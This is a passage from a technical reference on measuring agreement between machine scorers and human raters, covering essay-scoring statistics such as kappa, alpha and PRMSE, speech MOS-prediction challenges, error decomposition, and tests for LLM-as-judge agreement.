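They consider it a fault of kappa that the second machine scores lower, since that machine agrees with people more often and passes about the right number of essays. But it passes 75% of the good essays and 75% of the bad ones, so its verdict carries no information about an essay's quality, and a kappa of 0 seems right.

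Their preferred replacement is the agreement coefficient AC, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It keeps kappa's formula but assumes that markers guess only on essays they find hard to judge, which lowers the estimate of chance agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k), \qquad \pi_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

AC is steadier than kappa when one mark is very common, but it gives too high a score to a machine that gives every essay that mark. On the table of 100 essays, AC is 0.60 for the machine shown and 0.52 for one that always answers 2. With quadratic weights, which Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend, AC is 0.85 for both. They also say that a measure should penalize a machine that always gives the most common mark, and kappa does this better. Publishing the whole table of marks is safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

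### Several markers and missing marks

Cohen's kappa compares exactly two markers. If three or more people mark each essay, researchers can average Cohen's kappa over all pairs of markers or use Fleiss' kappa, which allows different people to mark different essays as long as the same number of people mark each one.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It has the form

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

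where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between marks given to the same essay, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between marks drawn at random from the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, with different formulas for unordered categories, ordered categories and equal steps. As Doewes and colleagues note, alpha works with any number of markers and with missing marks. This makes it the usual choice for crowdsourced ratings, where each person rates only some of the items.

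An intraclass correlation suits a different purpose, which is to find out how reliable the human marks are. It treats the markers as a random sample from a larger pool and splits the variance of their marks into a part due to real differences between essays, $\sigma_T^2$, and a part due to marker error, $\sigma_E^2$. The reliability of one person's mark, and of the average of $k$ people's marks, is then

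$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad\qquad \rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2/k}$$

Alpha with squared differences and the single-mark intraclass correlation are both 0.57 for the table of 100 essays, the same as QWK. This match is expected because Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that QWK and the intraclass correlation are essentially equivalent. Their result is another argument for squaring the weights. The choice among the three therefore depends mainly on how many markers there are and whether any marks are missing.

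### Noise in the human marks

Markers get tired, misread essays and interpret the instructions differently. Classical test theory, the standard model in educational measurement, describes a human mark $H$ as a true mark $T$ plus a random error $E$. The true mark is the average mark an essay would get from an unlimited number of markers.

Even a machine that always returned the true mark would not match human marks perfectly. Its correlation with them would be $\sigma_T/\sigma_H$, which is the square root of the reliability $\rho_H$ of the human marks. For any other machine $M$ whose errors are unrelated to the markers' errors,

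$$r(M,H) = r(M,T)\,\sqrt{\rho_H} \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(M,T)=\frac{r(M,H)}{\sqrt{\rho_H}}$$

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the human marks' reliability is a form of the attenuation formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. With a reliability of 0.64, a perfect scorer has a correlation of 0.80 with the human marks, and an observed correlation of 0.60 implies a correlation of 0.75 with the true marks. Spearman's full version also divides by the square root of the other variable's reliability. Essay researchers leave out this second division because they want to know how good the machine's marks are, including any noise.

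When two markers are equally reliable, the correlation between their marks equals the reliability of one mark. Two markers' scores would therefore correlate at 0.64 in this example, well below the perfect scorer's 0.80. Averaging two human marks for each essay raises the reliability to 0.78 and the highest correlation a scorer can reach with them to 0.88.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies this reasoning to QWK. If the machine's marks have the same mean and spread as the human ones, its highest possible QWK is also about the square root of the reliability. Uto also calculates a lower target, the QWK that another human marker would reach against the average of two markers. The table gives averages for ASAP and for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. BERT here is a standard scoring model that Uto trained on each data set.

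| QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human markers with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| One more person with the average of two | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect scorer with the average of two | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT with the average of two | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The published models had slightly different training or target marks, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the others, but both exceed the agreement between two people and are well below the ceiling. A fixed threshold of 0.70 looks arbitrary beside these figures, since agreement between two trained human markers on ELLIPSE falls below it.

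### Accuracy against the true mark

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) applies the same correction to errors instead of correlations. It measures how much better the machine predicts the true mark than a constant guess at the average would:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{E\big[(M-T)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

Nobody can observe $T$, but two human marks for the same essay are enough to estimate the size of the error. Their difference contains only marker error, so half its mean square estimates the error variance $\sigma_E^2$. A developer who compares the machine with one human mark per essay can subtract that amount from both parts of the fraction:

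$$\text{PRMSE} \approx 1-\frac{\text{MSE}(M,H)-\sigma_E^2}{\text{Var}(H)-\sigma_E^2}$$

Suppose the human marks have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.64, so $\sigma_E^2$ is 0.36, and the machine's mean squared error is 0.52. Without the correction, the reduction in error, or $R^2$, is 1 − 0.52/1 = 0.48. The correction subtracts the human marker's error of 0.36, which is nearly 70% of the machine's apparent error, from both the mean squared error and the variance, giving 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75.

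Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested the method at ETS on simulated data, where the true marks are known. They generated true marks for 10,000 responses on a scale from 1 to 6, then added random errors to simulate the marks given by 200 human markers and 25 machines. The human markers formed four groups of 50, with average correlations between markers of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. The machines ranged from useless to almost perfect.

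The first experiment compared the same marks from one good machine, which had an $R^2$ of 0.80 against the true marks, with those of many pairs of markers. The machine's correlation with a pair's average mark was 0.69 for markers who agreed poorly and 0.86 for those who agreed well, and $R^2$ ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80.

In the second, each machine had its own pair of markers, as happens when researchers test their systems on different data sets. Correlation, QWK and $R^2$ identified the worst machines but often ranked the others wrongly. Degradation, which is supposed to allow for differences between markers, ranked some near-perfect machines below some mediocre ones. The ranking by PRMSE matched the true ranking.

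The simulated markers' errors were random, zero on average and unrelated to the essay, as PRMSE assumes. Real markers may share a bias, for example towards long essays. Such a bias doesn't show up in their disagreements, so neither PRMSE nor Uto's ceiling corrects for it. PRMSE also needs many responses with two marks. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or about 500 if the markers' correlation is above 0.65. With only 100 responses and poor markers, some of their estimates were about 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. They also note that the correction doesn't change the ranking of machines when all are tested against the same human marks.

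PRMSE has no accepted threshold. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by worsening a machine's marks for one question in an English test for school pupils, then checking whether each pupil was placed in the same one of four proficiency levels as with human marks. With the machine's original marks, PRMSE was 0.99, and 99% of pupils were placed in the same level on a shortened test of 16 questions. Adding a constant to the machine's marks lowered PRMSE to 0.66 and the share of pupils in the same level to 92%. Stretching the marks lowered PRMSE to 0.68, but the share remained at 99%. The practical effect depended on the type of error and the length of the test, so a single threshold would be hard to justify.

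### Language models as markers

Most scoring models in this literature learned from essays that people had already marked, but general language models can mark essays without such training. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight and 4 proprietary models mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection, using the same prompt and marking guide. No open-weight model reached a QWK of 0.70. The best, GLM-5.2, had 0.604, and Gemma-4-31B was statistically tied with it despite having about 1/24 as many parameters.

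Part of the problem was that the models gave too many marks in the middle of the scale. QWK penalizes a narrow spread even when the essays are in the right order. For example, if a model's marks have a correlation of 0.75 with the human marks and the same mean, but half the standard deviation, its QWK is 0.60. Stretching its marks to match the human spread would raise that to 0.75.

Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert scores to the human scale. After this step, the three strongest models combined with essay length reached a QWK of 0.758, comparable to the agreement between two human markers. But essay length alone had a QWK of 0.688, higher than any single language model. This is within about 0.01 of the usual standard for operational use, so meeting that standard doesn't by itself show that a machine judges the quality of the writing. Human marks also correlated with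 length much more strongly than the models' marks did. Longer essays may be better, or markers may be giving credit for length, and agreement with those markers can't distinguish these explanations.

The conversion largely carried over to new essay questions, but it may not carry over as well to other kinds of marking. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a university would need to check a machine against its own markers. To estimate PRMSE as well, it would need two human marks for some of the assignments. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) notes the same requirement for school assessments.

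## Predicted listener ratings of speech, and measures of error

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of several listeners' ratings of a recording, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers use it to judge phone calls, online meetings and computer-generated voices, and researchers train models to predict it from the audio. Older scorers such as PESQ compare a recording with a clean reference recording. This doesn't suit synthetic speech, which may time and stress a sentence differently from any reference, so researchers usually compare a new model with an earlier learned scorer.

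Predicted listener ratings of speech are on the same scale as the actual ratings, so researchers commonly report error as well as correlation. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for reasons that apply to any scorer that outputs a rating.

### The 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reports the first of a series of public contests for MOS predictors. The main data came from one listening test with 38 English clips from each of 187 systems, which included text-to-speech programs, voice converters and some natural speech. Eight listeners rated the naturalness of each clip. Teams trained their models on 4,974 clips, and the organisers tested them on 1,066 others. A second, "out-of-domain" track used Chinese speech from a different listening test, with only 136 labelled clips for training and 540 for testing.

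The organisers calculated mean squared error and the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, both for single clips (utterance level) and for system averages (system level). They based the ranking on system-level Spearman correlation because contests between speech synthesizers are mainly about which system is better. They considered squared error more straightforward for a developer assessing an unfinished system.

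| Entry | Clips: MSE | Clips: Spearman | Systems: MSE | Systems: Spearman | Chinese systems: MSE | Chinese systems: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T11 | 0.179 | 0.894 | 0.101 | 0.939 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| T19 | 0.187 | 0.889 | 0.091 | 0.938 | 0.070 | 0.969 |
| T17 (UTMOS) | 0.165 | 0.897 | 0.090 | 0.936 | 0.030 | 0.979 |
| T06 | 0.238 | 0.860 | 0.143 | 0.922 | 0.538 | 0.970 |
| Baseline SSL-MOS | 0.277 | 0.869 | 0.148 | 0.921 | 0.099 | 0.975 |
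| Baseline MOSA-Net | 0.309 | 0.811 | 0.162 | 0.900 | 0.071 | 0.954 |
| Baseline LDNet | 0.334 | 0.785 | 0.178 | 0.873 | 0.091 | 0.934 |

T11 won the main track but came fifth on system-level error, while UTMOS came third and had the lowest error. The top three entries were only 0.003 apart on Spearman correlation, and the best baseline was 0.018 behind the winner. Across all entries, the three system-level correlations were almost interchangeable, while squared error followed them less closely. Huang and colleagues suggest that later studies could report just Spearman correlation and squared error.

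The two measures diverge much more on the Chinese track, where T06 ranked the systems nearly as well as UTMOS did but had 18 times the squared error.

Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, explain how their entry works. A speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio turns the recording into features for each short slice of sound, further layers predict a score for each slice, and the average is the prediction. During training the model also receives the identity of the listener, because some people rate more generously than others. At test time it predicts for an artificial "mean listener". Part of the training objective compares pairs of clips. If the true scores of two clips differ by $d$ and the predicted scores by $\hat d$, the penalty is

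$$\max\big(0,\ |d-\hat d|-\alpha\big)$$

so the model can ignore errors in the difference up to the margin $\alpha$. The final entry combined 17 such networks with 48 simpler models.

### The 2026 edition

The organisers extended the series to music and other audio in 2025, then returned to speech. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 18 teams in three tracks. Spearman correlation is still the main measure, but it is now calculated at utterance level.

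| Prediction target | Best utterance-level Spearman |
|---|---|
| Quality of noisy speech after enhancement | 0.779 |
| Preference between two enhanced versions of the same speech | 0.487 |
| Quality of emotional synthetic speech | 0.758 |
| How well that speech conveys the intended emotion | 0.785 |

In the third track, teams predicted how closely synthetic speech matched a reference recording in speaker and accent, and most found accent similarity harder to predict than speaker similarity. Most entries beat the baselines. In the emotion task, the baselines included Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with the same instructions as the listeners.

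Preferences were much harder to predict than ratings. Part of the gap probably arises because every preference compares two versions of the same utterance, so recognising a noisy recording doesn't help. The models correctly identified the preferred version more often when listeners had a stronger preference. The team that did best on preferences reused its rating predictions, subtracting one version's predicted rating from the other's.

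### Three parts of the squared error

A short derivation shows how T06 could order systems so well and still have such a large error. Let $d_i = m_i - h_i$ be the miss on clip $i$. The average of the squares of any set of numbers is the square of their average plus their variance, so

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar m-\bar h)^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

With $s_m$ and $s_h$ for the standard deviations of the predictions and the human ratings (dividing by $n$) and $r$ for their Pearson correlation, the variance of the difference is $s_m^2+s_h^2-2r\,s_m s_h$. Adding and subtracting $2s_m s_h$ gives

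$$\text{MSE} = (\bar m-\bar h)^2 + (s_m-s_h)^2 + 2\,s_m s_h(1-r)$$

The three parts measure error in the average, error in the spread, and imperfect correlation. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, proposed this breakdown for checking simulations against measurements because the parts add up to the total.

As a check, we can use the five outputs from the start of this reference, which people rated 1 to 5. The variance of those ratings is 2. The last column is for a scorer that gives every output a 3.

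| Part of the error | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | 4.84 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong spread | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 5.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The totals for A, B and C match the errors calculated directly. All of scorer C's error comes from its constant offset. If the offset were three points instead of one, its error would be 9, but its correlation would still be 1.

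The constant scorer's error equals the variance of the ratings, $s_h^2$, a general result that *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) also derives. This is a useful baseline, and some informative scorers have a higher error. When a scorer's average and spread match those of the ratings, its error is $2(1-r)s_h^2$, which is larger than $s_h^2$ whenever its correlation with the ratings, $r$, is below 0.5. For example, such a scorer with a correlation of 0.4 has an error of $1.2s_h^2$, which is higher than the constant scorer's even though the constant scorer doesn't rank the samples.

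Such a scorer can reduce its error by pulling its predictions towards the average. For a given correlation, the error is lowest when the spread is $s_m = r\,s_h$, where it equals $(1-r^2)s_h^2$. Scorer B has a correlation of 0.8, and moving each of its scores a fifth of the way towards 3 lowers its error from 0.80 to 0.72 without changing the order of any pair. The third part of its error also depends on the spread, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.64 even though $r$ is unchanged. A smaller third part therefore does not prove better ranking.

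Training can have the same effect. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, observed on eight data sets that a network's correlation stopped improving while its squared error continued to fall. They explain that a model can lower its error by correcting the average and spread of its predictions, with little change in correlation. UTMOS shows a similar pattern. Replacing one network with the full combination of 65 models cut the error on single clips by 24%, from 0.216 to 0.165, but raised Spearman only from 0.890 to 0.896 and Pearson from 0.894 to 0.899. If both versions had had the ideal average and spread, the increase in Pearson would have lowered the error by less than 5%.

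The same formula explains T06's error. A scorer with Pearson correlation $r$ cannot have an error below $(1-r^2)s_h^2$. On the Chinese systems, UTMOS had a correlation of 0.988 and an error of 0.030, so the variance of the human ratings can be at most about 1.26. T06 had a correlation of 0.957, so a straight-line correction would reduce its error from 0.538 to about 0.11 or less. Roughly four fifths of its error came from predictions with the wrong average or spread.

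Random variation in listeners' ratings adds to every scorer's error. Pieper and Voran (2026) show in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* that the expected error cannot fall below the variance of individual votes divided by the number of votes per clip.

### Ratings from different listening tests

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, so the same clip gets a lower rating among good clips than among bad ones. This effect, called range-equalizing bias, can make a scorer's average differ from the listeners' average even when the scorer has no flaw.

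Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias with the 187 systems of the 2022 challenge. They ran four new listening tests with 200 new listeners in total. The first test included the better half of the systems, and each later test kept roughly the better half of the previous group, until 11 systems remained, five of which were natural speech.

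Many clips from those 11 systems got a 1 in the new test with only those systems, though none had in the original test. The worst of the 11 lost 1.28 points. The largest drop in each of the other three tests was between 0.89 and 1.11 points, and no system gained more than 0.15 in any test. Listeners still gave mostly high ratings, so they had kept some sense of absolute quality. But a scorer that reproduced the original ratings exactly would be more than a point wrong about some systems in the new tests.

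The ranking of the same 11 systems also changed, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.31 between the original test and the narrowest one. Most of the changes involved systems that the original test could not reliably separate. Two of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the original test, and both still did in the narrowest test, where 25 pairs differed significantly. A narrower range therefore makes small differences easier to detect, but it also changes what the ratings mean.

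Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that the bias may also distort comparisons over time. Researchers reported a MOS of 4.53 for the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but competition from better systems may explain part of the decline. Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting only correlations and not error. Kuan and colleagues do this for rated sound clips, and note that rank correlations are particularly suitable when rating scales vary between evaluators.

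### Mapping scores before calculating the error

Telecommunications engineers usually keep the error but first adjust the predictions to each listening test. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, covers the procedure in ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation* (2020), better known as P.1401. The researcher fits a curve from the scorer's numbers to the human ratings, typically

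$$m' = a + b\,m + c\,m^2 + d\,m^3$$

and chooses the four constants that make the error smallest while the curve never changes direction. The mapping therefore preserves the order of the predictions. Image and video researchers do much the same. *A ParaBoost Stereoscopic Image Quality Assessment (PBSIQA) System* (2016), for instance, fits an S-shaped curve to viewers' ratings of 3D images.

The case for mapping predicted scores onto the listeners' scale before computing error is that two groups of people also disagree about the scale, so it would be unfair to penalize a scorer for an offset that another human panel would also show. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) compares online listeners with a laboratory panel on the same speech, under 50 types of degradation. The two sets of average ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 and a root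 mean squared error of 0.237 points, which a straight-line mapping lowered to 0.214.

But the mapping is fitted to the same listener ratings used to test the scorer, so it removes any miscalibration, whether the listeners or the scorer caused it. In *ConferencingSpeech 2022 Challenge*, Yi, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report both raw and mapped errors for a contest on online-meeting speech. They fitted one cubic mapping per scorer and data set and ranked the teams by mapped error. On a set of phone recordings, team 14 had the largest raw error of all 20 entries including baselines, 0.711 points, but came fourth with a mapped error of 0.250. Team 1 came third with a mapped error of 0.247, and its raw error was only 0.351. Both teams were tested against the same listeners, so the listeners cannot explain the difference in raw error.

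Mapping also makes the error largely redundant with Pearson correlation for comparing scorers, although the error is in points on the rating scale. After the best straight-line mapping, the squared error is $(1-r^2)s_h^2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $s_h^2$ is the variance of the human ratings. On a single data set, it therefore ranks scorers with positive correlations in the same order as Pearson does. With a cubic mapping, the two rankings can differ slightly. On Yi and colleagues' test set from the Technical University of Berlin, ranking the 20 entries by mapped error or by Pearson correlation gives the same order except for one swap.

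Comparisons between data sets remain difficult. P.1401 also includes an outlier ratio, the share of predictions that differ from the MOS by more than its 95% confidence interval.

| Data set | Pearson | Mapped error | Outlier ratio | Average confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (simulated and recorded meeting speech) | 0.970 | 0.280 | 42% | 0.20 |
| Phone recordings | 0.668 | 0.237 | 15% | 0.35 |

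Each row gives the entry with the lowest mapped error. The Tencent clips have a much higher correlation but also a larger error and nearly three times as many outliers. Their ratings cover a wider range, which raises the correlation. The ratings are also more precise, so a smaller error is enough to make a prediction an outlier.

It is most informative to report both errors, as Yi and colleagues do and as *Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025) does for headset speech. A large gap between them means the scorer needs recalibrating for that kind of test. Fitting the mapping on separate clips from the same listening test would be even stricter, because only corrections that carry over to other clips would then reduce the error.

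### Whether ordinal ratings may be averaged

All these error measures treat the MOS as a quantity, although each vote is a choice between ordered words. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a review which found that listeners do not perceive the category names as equally spaced, and that the spacing may vary by language. If the steps are uneven, the average depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the words. Suppose one clip gets four votes of 3, and another gets 2, 2, 2 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 to 2.75. If "excellent" is counted as 7 instead of 5 because it is much further above "good", the same votes give the second clip the higher average, 3.25 to 3.

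The median avoids this objection because it depends only on order, but it discards a lot of detail. Eight whole-number votes from 1 to 5 can have 33 different averages but only 9 different medians, so many clips would tie.

Pieper and Voran defend the average with a different definition of quality. They assume every recording has a true quality on a continuous scale and that the average vote converges to it as the number of listeners grows. On that assumption, averaging is correct and more listeners always help. They call the assumption the bedrock of all subjective tests, but it can't settle the dispute, because it defines quality as whatever the average measures. Other researchers have proposed replacing the plain average with methods such as maximum-likelihood estimation. As Pieper and Voran point out, nobody can observe the true quality, so the arguments for and against these methods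 rely on simulations and on how well the methods withstand artificial changes to the votes.

The disagreement matters less when votes clearly favour one clip. Suppose that, for every category, at least as many listeners rated clip X in that category or higher as did so for clip Y. Then X's average is at least as high under any numbering that preserves the order of the categories. The order of the averages can change only when neither clip meets this condition against the other, as in the example, where the second clip has both the lowest votes and the highest. Publishing the vote counts lets readers check for this. A rank-based significance test also helps, and Cooper and Yamagishi used one (the Mann-Whitney test) even though they reported averages.

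Squared error also treats the steps on the rating scale as equal, so a small difference in error between two scorers is weak evidence that the one with the lower error is closer to what listeners heard. It is better evidence that this scorer is closer to the mean opinion score (MOS), which is sometimes what the user needs.

### When error matters more than order

A phone company might raise an alarm when predicted call quality falls below a fixed MOS, and a developer might release a voice only if its predicted MOS is at least 4. These thresholds are average listener ratings, so the predictions have to match the listeners' actual averages. Of the five outputs above, only the fourth and fifth have average listener ratings of 4 or more. Scorer C also passes the third, despite its perfect correlation, and scorer A passes none. Scorer B makes ranking errors but passes only the fourth and fifth.

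Raw error is the relevant measure for these uses because live calls have no human ratings to fit a mapping to. A mapping can still help if the developer fits it in advance and doesn't change it afterward. ITU published one for PESQ, a single formula that converts raw scores, which run from −0.5 to 4.5, to the MOS scale. The formula is based on a large collection of ratings from different applications and languages, and it lets users of different PESQ programs compare their scores.

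An average error over all clips can understate the error near a particular threshold. In the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge, every team predicted the ratings of poor systems accurately, and the larger errors tended to be on middling and good ones. A developer with a pass mark of 4 should therefore measure the error on systems rated close to 4, using ratings from a test with a similar range of quality.

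## Language models as judges, and agreement between people

Most LLM judges have not been trained on the ratings they are supposed to match, so developers have to check the judges' verdicts against people's. Developers usually compare how often the judge agrees with a person with how often two people agree with each other. In the best-known example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

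### MT-Bench and the effect of ties

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six chatbots answered all of them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. They could declare a tie but were told to do so sparingly. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, because it tended to favour whichever answer came first. If its verdict changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie.

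The table gives the rates of agreement, with the number of votes in brackets.

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people, first question | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |

The widely quoted figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out ties. On the first question, leaving them out discards 36% of the comparisons and raises GPT-4's agreement with people by 19 points. The counts imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of the discarded comparisons. Leaving out ties also changes the result on the follow-up questions, where GPT-4's agreement with people is one point below people's agreement with each other when ties are included and three points above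 it when they are not.

Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%. But Claude often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and only 1,475 of its 3,062 comparisons remained after ties were removed, compared with 1,944 of 3,066 for GPT-4.

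GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties, also depended on which chatbots were compared, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

Those judges are now obsolete, but *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, reports the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.6. Six people each labelled 30 responses for whether they broke a given rule, so that two people judged each of 90 responses. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.71), and two people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With 90 responses, the figure for agreement between people has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the judge may agree with people as often as they agree with each other. The judge's 86.7% also doesn't show progress since GPT-4's 85%, because spotting a broken rule is a different task from choosing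 the better answer.

### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another

As with the summary labellers, a judge that predicts the majority preference can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with one another. If 80% of raters prefer answer A on every pair, two raters agree 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks A without reading the answers agrees with a rater 80% of the time.

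If each rater picks the majority's choice with probability $p$ and the judge does so with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the judge agrees with a rater with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The judge's agreement with a rater exceeds the agreement between two raters whenever $q$ is larger than $p$ (and $p$ is above one half). A judge that beats human agreement therefore predicts the majority better than one person does, which is a low standard. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.85$, the judge agrees with a rater 71% of the time, compared with 68% for a second rater. But the majority vote of three raters would agree with a fourth 74% of the time.

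A rate of agreement also doesn't show whether errors are random or repeated. Random human errors tend to cancel out as more people vote, but a judge may make the same mistake on every run. *Beyond correlation* points out that statisticians designed chance-corrected measures for random human errors, not for a machine's repeatable ones. The majority of raters can also be wrong. If most of them miss a false claim in a fluent answer, a judge that catches it scores lower on agreement.

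Zheng and colleagues recognised part of the problem and proposed a higher ceiling, the agreement between a person and the majority vote. On the first question, this ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell short by 5 and 15 points, respectively.

This ceiling is less informative than it looks, because few people voted on each comparison and each person's own vote counts towards the majority. With two votes per comparison, and half credit when they differ, the ceiling is always $(1+a)/2$, where $a$ is the agreement between two people. That gives 90.5% and 81.5%, almost exactly the published values. Without ties, the method used earlier for summary labellers puts the true ceiling between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range, so we cannot tell from these data whether it had room to improve.

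Some recent studies compare LLM judges with the average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's ratings and so easier to match. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three LLM judges and three people rated the same items. The judges' average had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the people's average, which the paper describes as at least as high as the 0.71 between two individual people. But if two people correlate at 0.71, the reliability formula for essay markers predicts a correlation of about 0.88 between the averages of two separate groups of three. The LLM panel therefore probably matched the human panel less well than a second human panel would have.

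*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares language model judges with the combined labels of five experts. On whether a submission was valid, the judge's kappa with the combined labels was 0.82, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge only matched the least consistent pair, even though the combined labels were more reliable than any one expert's.

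Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. For *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese collection for testing document search, four people and three language models rated how relevant documents were, with two prompts for each model.

| Who is compared | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two LLM judges | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A person and an LLM judge | 0.32 to 0.53 |

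Any two people agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with a person. Judges less biased towards high or low scores had higher kappas, so recalibration might close some of the gap.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaced the informal comparison with a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

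1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the left-out person does. For categories, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For ratings, it is the root mean squared difference.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. If they are equally close, the item counts towards both.
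4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge can pass even if it matches the group less well than a person does. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and enough items, a judge with a value of 0.70 passes when the person's value is 0.85. Passing means the judge is a reasonable alternative to hiring one more person, given the saving.

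Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. With some form of prompt, at least one model passed the test on every data set except MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68% of the time and two people agreed with each other 66% of the time, but GPT-4o did not win against any of the three experts. When people disagree a lot, it is hard to establish who is closer to the rest, so judges rarely pass. A judge can therefore fail because the evidence is too weak, even if it is no worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a failure may alert researchers to unclear instructions or unsuitable raters.

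To compare judges, they recommend averaging $\rho^f$ over the people, which gives the average advantage probability. It usually ranks judges much as accuracy or Pearson correlation does, but on SummEval the order was nearly reversed.

| Judge, without examples in the prompt | Pearson | Average advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.54 |
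| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral v3 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Mistral's ratings were the closest to people's but hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of ratings, which can let a judge score well by always giving a typical rating. All six judges failed the test on this data set, but adding four examples to the prompt helped. With those examples, GPT-4o mini beat 77% of the people on average in random samples of 100 items and three people.

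The judge that always answers A would also pass. With three raters who each prefer A 80% of the time, $\rho^f$ is 0.99 and $\rho^h$ is 0.87. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjusted version of the test for data in which one label dominates. The result also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan's judge matched experts but not crowdworkers, so a judge like it might pass with the first group and fail with the second.

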